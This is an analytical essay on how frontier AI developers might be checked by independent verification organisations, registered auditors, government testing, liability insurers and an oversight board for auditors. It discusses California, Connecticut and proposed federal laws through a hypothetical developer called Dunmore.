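GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law as enacted. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

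The reward for hiring one is small. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the audit could help either side. If Dunmore commissioned an audit, received a bad report and launched its chatbot anyway, the injured person's lawyers would cite the report.

Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding. The law does not require these reports to include the IVO's findings about any developer, so the state may not learn from them that a particular model is dangerous.

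BSA, the software trade group, objected to SB 813 in August, arguing that the state might favour particular methods before the field had matured. It also feared that companies would feel they needed a state-designated verifier even where another form of accountability would suit them better. The first objection has some merit, since the agency must write its criteria while frontier auditing has few settled methods. The law reduces this risk by requiring the agency to revise its criteria regularly and to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

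Under California's AB 1405, auditors must join a state register from January 2029 before they can offer or conduct audits of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). California doesn't require frontier developers to have such an audit, but a developer that chose to have its SB 53 compliance audited would have to use a registered auditor.

Auditors register mostly by supplying information, such as their certifications and the standards they apply, without any examination of their skill. The rules on conduct are more demanding. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or hold interests that would impair their independence, although reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such an interest. They must disclose gaps in their access, which would make it harder to present a week of interviews as a full inspection. They also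 may not retaliate against employees who report them to the authorities.

An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only forbids individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for Dunmore can therefore write it a favourable report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

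The finished report goes to the company that commissioned it. The agency can investigate complaints and strike a dishonest auditor off the register, but AB 1405 sets up no regular inspection of auditors' work. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law and received very few. Outsiders who never see an audit report can't easily complain about it, so California would depend mainly on complaints from the auditors' own employees. Running the register may cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to an estimate for an earlier version of the bill in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

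### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut comes closer to Hadfield's idea because it lets verifiers compete over standards as well as methods. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. Each applicant names the harms it will check for, proposes an acceptable level of risk, and chooses how to measure whether models stay within it.

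A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private person sues over injury or property damage and the harm falls within the scope the state approved. It cannot use it against the attorney general or a state agency. It loses the benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. These conditions are well chosen because they would, for example, prevent Dunmore from hiding its worst biology scores from the IVO and then showing a jury the certificate.

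The Act does not specify who pays the IVOs. It requires them to have policies on conflicts of interest, but doesn't stop a developer from comparing the five definitions of acceptable risk and picking the easiest to meet. The department can protect against this mainly by refusing a weak definition at the start or withdrawing approval later. One ground for withdrawal is that a verified model caused the harm the IVO was supposed to guard against because of a material weakness in the IVO's methods.

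The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then it should know how many developers took part, but probably not whether verified models cause fewer serious accidents, because even unverified models rarely cause them.

### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes much further. It would require the largest developers to retain an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce if, over three years, they have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller frontier developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The revenue threshold for that audit is only $50 million over three years, combined with $1 billion of spending, so it would cover some of the well-funded start-ups that the Illinois law does not. The bill, which has sponsors from both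 parties, was in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The IVO would judge whether a developer's safety policy is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it. A rival of Dunmore that promised only to "consider biological risks where appropriate" could no longer earn a good report by keeping that promise. The IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not redact it first, as it can in Illinois, or withhold a finding after receiving it.

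If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend work on the model. For less urgent problems, the developer would have to say how it planned to respond, and the IVO would give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for actions such as refusing access or failing to answer a report. It doesn't expressly penalise a developer that answers on time but declines to make a correction, though the department could write rules that make some corrections compulsory.

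The test of adequacy also gives the verifier a lot of discretion. Risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both. Dunmore would supply much of the evidence about benefits, and nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe with much confidence. Two honest IVOs might reach opposite conclusions, so an IVO that wants to keep its client could choose the favourable conclusion and still defend it.

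The bill requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, but its main customers would be a handful of AI companies. The bill would also protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, except where the IVO's wilful misconduct resulted in death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But because IVOs could not be sued for carelessness, the threat of losing the licence would be nearly the only penalty deterring it.

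### Would verifiers compete on leniency?

Weil's main objection is that developers will choose whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. He compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued securities could shop around for a good rating, which put pressure on the agencies to be lenient. Competition in regulatory markets could put the same pressure on verifiers, even though it is meant to improve safety checks.

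The more a certificate is worth, the more reason a developer has to choose a lenient verifier. Suppose a strict IVO has a 50 per cent chance of passing Dunmore's chatbot and a lenient one has a 95 per cent chance. If certification saves Dunmore 10 in legal costs, whichever IVO grants it, the lenient IVO is worth 4.5 more to Dunmore. If certification saves only 1, the difference is 0.45. California reduced this incentive when it dropped the presumption of reasonable care, but it also gave developers much less reason to seek verification at all, a trade-off that any voluntary scheme faces.

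Reputation can instead favour strict IVOs. If juries and customers know which IVO is strict, its certificate might save Dunmore 20. The strict IVO is then worth 10 on average (half of 20), compared with 9.5 for the lenient one. Some of Gujarat's factories did pay more for accurate auditors, but too few to keep auditors honest across the market. Outsiders will find it even harder to judge the quality of a frontier AI audit, much of which is confidential.

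Paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch failed in the model in *Both eyes open*, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han. In this evolutionary model, developers and private regulators gradually adopt whatever behaviour pays best, and the bounties failed because developers adjusted to the regulator they faced. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a regulator earns a fee of 10 and careful checking costs it 4. A developer that knows its regulator is careful behaves well, so the regulator collects no bounty and is left with 6. A careless regulator catches nobody either, but keeps the full 10. Raising the bounty makes no difference, because the careful regulator never collects it.

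Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend rewarding every private regulator unless the government discovers that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Suppose the reward is 10. The careful IVO now makes 16. The careless IVO misses its client's unsafe behaviour, and if the government discovers half of such failures, it makes 15 on average. The careful IVO makes more than the careless one as long as the government discovers more than 40 per cent of them.

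The result therefore depends on someone finding the failures afterwards, and on companies knowing how careful their verifier is. The federal bill's licensing rules create a similar incentive. An IVO must lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to meet the safety standard, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction. But many failures would never be discovered, because a dangerous model may go for years without causing a disaster. The bill also lets the department order extra assessments that "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and this is therefore among its most valuable provisions, provided that the department uses it routinely.

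Weil doubts that governments could police verifiers well. He argues that if a public body had enough expertise to second-guess them, there would be little reason to outsource the work. That goes too far, because a public body could check a sample of the verifiers' work, as in Gujarat's back-checks, with far fewer people than it would need to do all the verification itself.

### The government as tester

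A government that tests models itself doesn't need to worry about verifiers trying to win clients. Stein and colleagues weigh three things in deciding whether an audit should be public: how much harm a failure could cause, how sensitive the information is, and how costly it is to verify the developer's claims. Frontier models rate high on all three, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access.

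The argument for public testing applies well to Dunmore's biology test. The test's most revealing questions and answers could help someone build a weapon, and government scientists may know things about weapons that no private auditor is allowed to know. By contrast, an audit of who signed the launch approval needs neither secrecy nor rare expertise.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that moved the United States towards government testing. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes it as a pivot towards overseeing the most powerful models, at least for their national-security implications. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) explains that the order calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement,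 but Lawfare argues that the administration has created one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A power like that is a stronger deterrent than most fines in AI law. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of those two models. If Dunmore skipped a test to launch two weeks early and then lost the same number of days, it would have gained nothing and would also have to explain the withdrawal to its customers.

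But outsiders can't tell how the government uses this power. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Some secrecy about the tests is necessary, but it is much harder to defend hiding the criteria and the reasons for decisions. Outsiders need both to check whether officials treat competing developers alike or clear a dangerous model for political reasons.

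Public testers can also grow too close to the industry they oversee, as managers at the Federal Aviation Administration did when they sided with Boeing over the agency's own specialists. A government that wants its country to win a technological race, or to use the models itself, has its own reasons to overlook a bad result.

Staffing is the most immediate constraint. Stein and colleagues think a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States may need hundreds of staff for this work, as in nuclear safety. The evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office had far fewer when enforcement began. With too few staff, a 30-day test period could pass without anyone trying hard to break the model.

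Even a well-staffed regulator needs a reason to check. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by Alalawi and colleagues, models developers, users and regulators in the same evolutionary way as *Both eyes open*. In the model, regulating costs money, and trustworthy AI emerges only if regulators have an incentive to do it well. Governments can reward regulators that perform well, which produces some trustworthy development if the technology isn't too risky for users. Alternatively, users can trust AI only when its regulators are effective, which works if regulation isn't too expensive. This second solution requires users to know how effective a regulator is, so it can't work if the testing programme is secret. The model is abstract and contains no data on real regulators, but it gives a reason not to assume that officials will check simply because they have no client.

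### Insurers who pay for their mistakes

Weil, a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would replace IVOs with insurers. Frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance, as drivers must in nearly every US state. An insurer that assessed a developer too leniently would eventually have to pay the claims, and one that charged too much would lose the customer. Insurers could hire the same specialists as IVOs, but the specialists would answer to a company with its own money at stake.

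His main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, much like auditees paying their own auditors. Weil replies that the buyers of an electrical product are usually the people it might hurt, so they insist on serious tests. But many of the people an AI model could harm have never bought or used it. Even so, car insurers fund crash-safety ratings, including ratings of how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, because they pay for pedestrians' injuries too.

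Suppose skipping the biology test would earn Dunmore $2 million and raise the chance of a $500 million claim from 1 to 2 per cent a year. The insurer's expected payout would rise from $5 million to $10 million, so it would have to charge Dunmore at least $5 million more or refuse cover until the company ran the test. Either response would make skipping the test unprofitable before anyone was hurt, and no regulator would have to prove a violation.

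The insurer still has to find out that Dunmore skipped the test. It can demand records as a condition of cover, and insurers can often refuse to pay a customer who lied to them. Weil also wants developers to bear part of every loss, since a fully insured company would have less reason to be careful.

Critics doubt that anyone can price a risk with so little history. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and that they can charge more when the evidence is thin. A developer could then lower its premium by making its models easier to evaluate. This is a good answer for moderate losses, because an insurer doesn't need an exact probability to see that a company that contains its agents is a better risk than one that doesn't.

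Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance probably won't work unless companies are liable for the harm they cause. Insurers care about harm that leads to claims, so they have little reason to worry about a hiring tool whose rejected applicants never learn that software scored them, or about a weapon that nobody can trace to a particular chatbot.

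An insurer may also want to keep a bad finding quiet. If its inspectors find that Dunmore's safeguards are weak, publishing that could help injured people win claims the insurer would have to pay. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Without that rule, the insurer would have a strong reason to find faults and get them fixed, but little reason to tell the public.

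### Losses too large or too rare to insure

Some disasters would cause more damage than any plausible insurance policy could cover. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil gave the example of an AI system that kills a million people. After a still larger catastrophe, there might be no courts left to award damages.

A limit on cover weakens the insurer's incentive to require precautions well before that point. Suppose Dunmore's chatbot has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $10 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $100,000 a year, so it has little reason to insist on a precaution that costs Dunmore $1 million, even one that would remove the danger.

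Even an insurer that can afford rare losses may underprice them for years before a claim exposes the mistake. If the true chance of a claim is 1 per cent a year and the insurer assumes it is 0.1 per cent, it still has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim. Throughout that time it would look well managed, and its low premiums would win business from more careful competitors, much as leniency can win clients for an auditor.

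Weil accepts that insurance alone can't deal with extreme risks and wants public oversight of them. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as US law does with nuclear reactor operators. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another. For near misses, courts could award extra damages based on the disaster that almost happened.

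He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses would reduce the extreme risks, because preventing either requires secure models and contained agents. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, since weak containment caused a fairly modest loss and could contribute to a much worse one. The argument works less well for biological weapons. A chatbot that could help build one may not cause any small claims first, so ordinary losses would not prompt the insurer to pay for the biology test.

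Other proposals would put more money at risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money as collateral and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined disaster occurs, they lose some or all of the collateral. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence. The bonds would give investors a reason to study a developer's safety, but they could pay out only what those investors had put up.

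Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as the insurer. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to join a disaster insurance programme and pay premiums based on their risk, so the government could influence their behaviour directly through the price. A government can absorb far larger losses than a private insurer, though Trout notes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe. The government would also have to judge how dangerous each model was, so it would need the expert public staff that private insurance was meant to make unnecessary.

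### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, includes an auditor of auditors among its alternatives to the ordinary arrangement in which the audited company pays its auditor. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. US listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board reviews a sample of the audits and can fine or ban firms that did them badly. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory levy, so an audit firm can't threaten its income.

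This leaves the conflict of interest in place but makes a false report riskier for the auditor. In the invented example based on Gujarat, a false report stopped being worthwhile once the regulator had about a 17 per cent chance of detecting it. An oversight board for frontier AI might exceed that chance, because there are few enough developers for it to re-examine part of every audit each year. It would need the unredacted reports and working papers, and the freedom to choose some new tests.

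Legislators have already drafted most of the provisions needed to oversee auditors. AB 1405 makes auditors keep the evidence for their conclusions for ten years, though nobody routinely inspects it. The FRONTIER Act would give officials access to unredacted assessments and let them order a repeat assessment. It would also charge developers a fee to cover its registration scheme, which Congress could extend to pay for regular inspections of IVOs. If the fee were somewhat larger, the department could also choose and pay each developer's IVO, so the developer would no longer be the client.

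An oversight board can also be compromised. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because its senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from board employees who had left for KPMG or hoped to work there. An AI board would have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists as the firms it inspected, and most of those firms could probably pay them more. It would need competitive salaries and a waiting period before its inspectors could join firms they had inspected.
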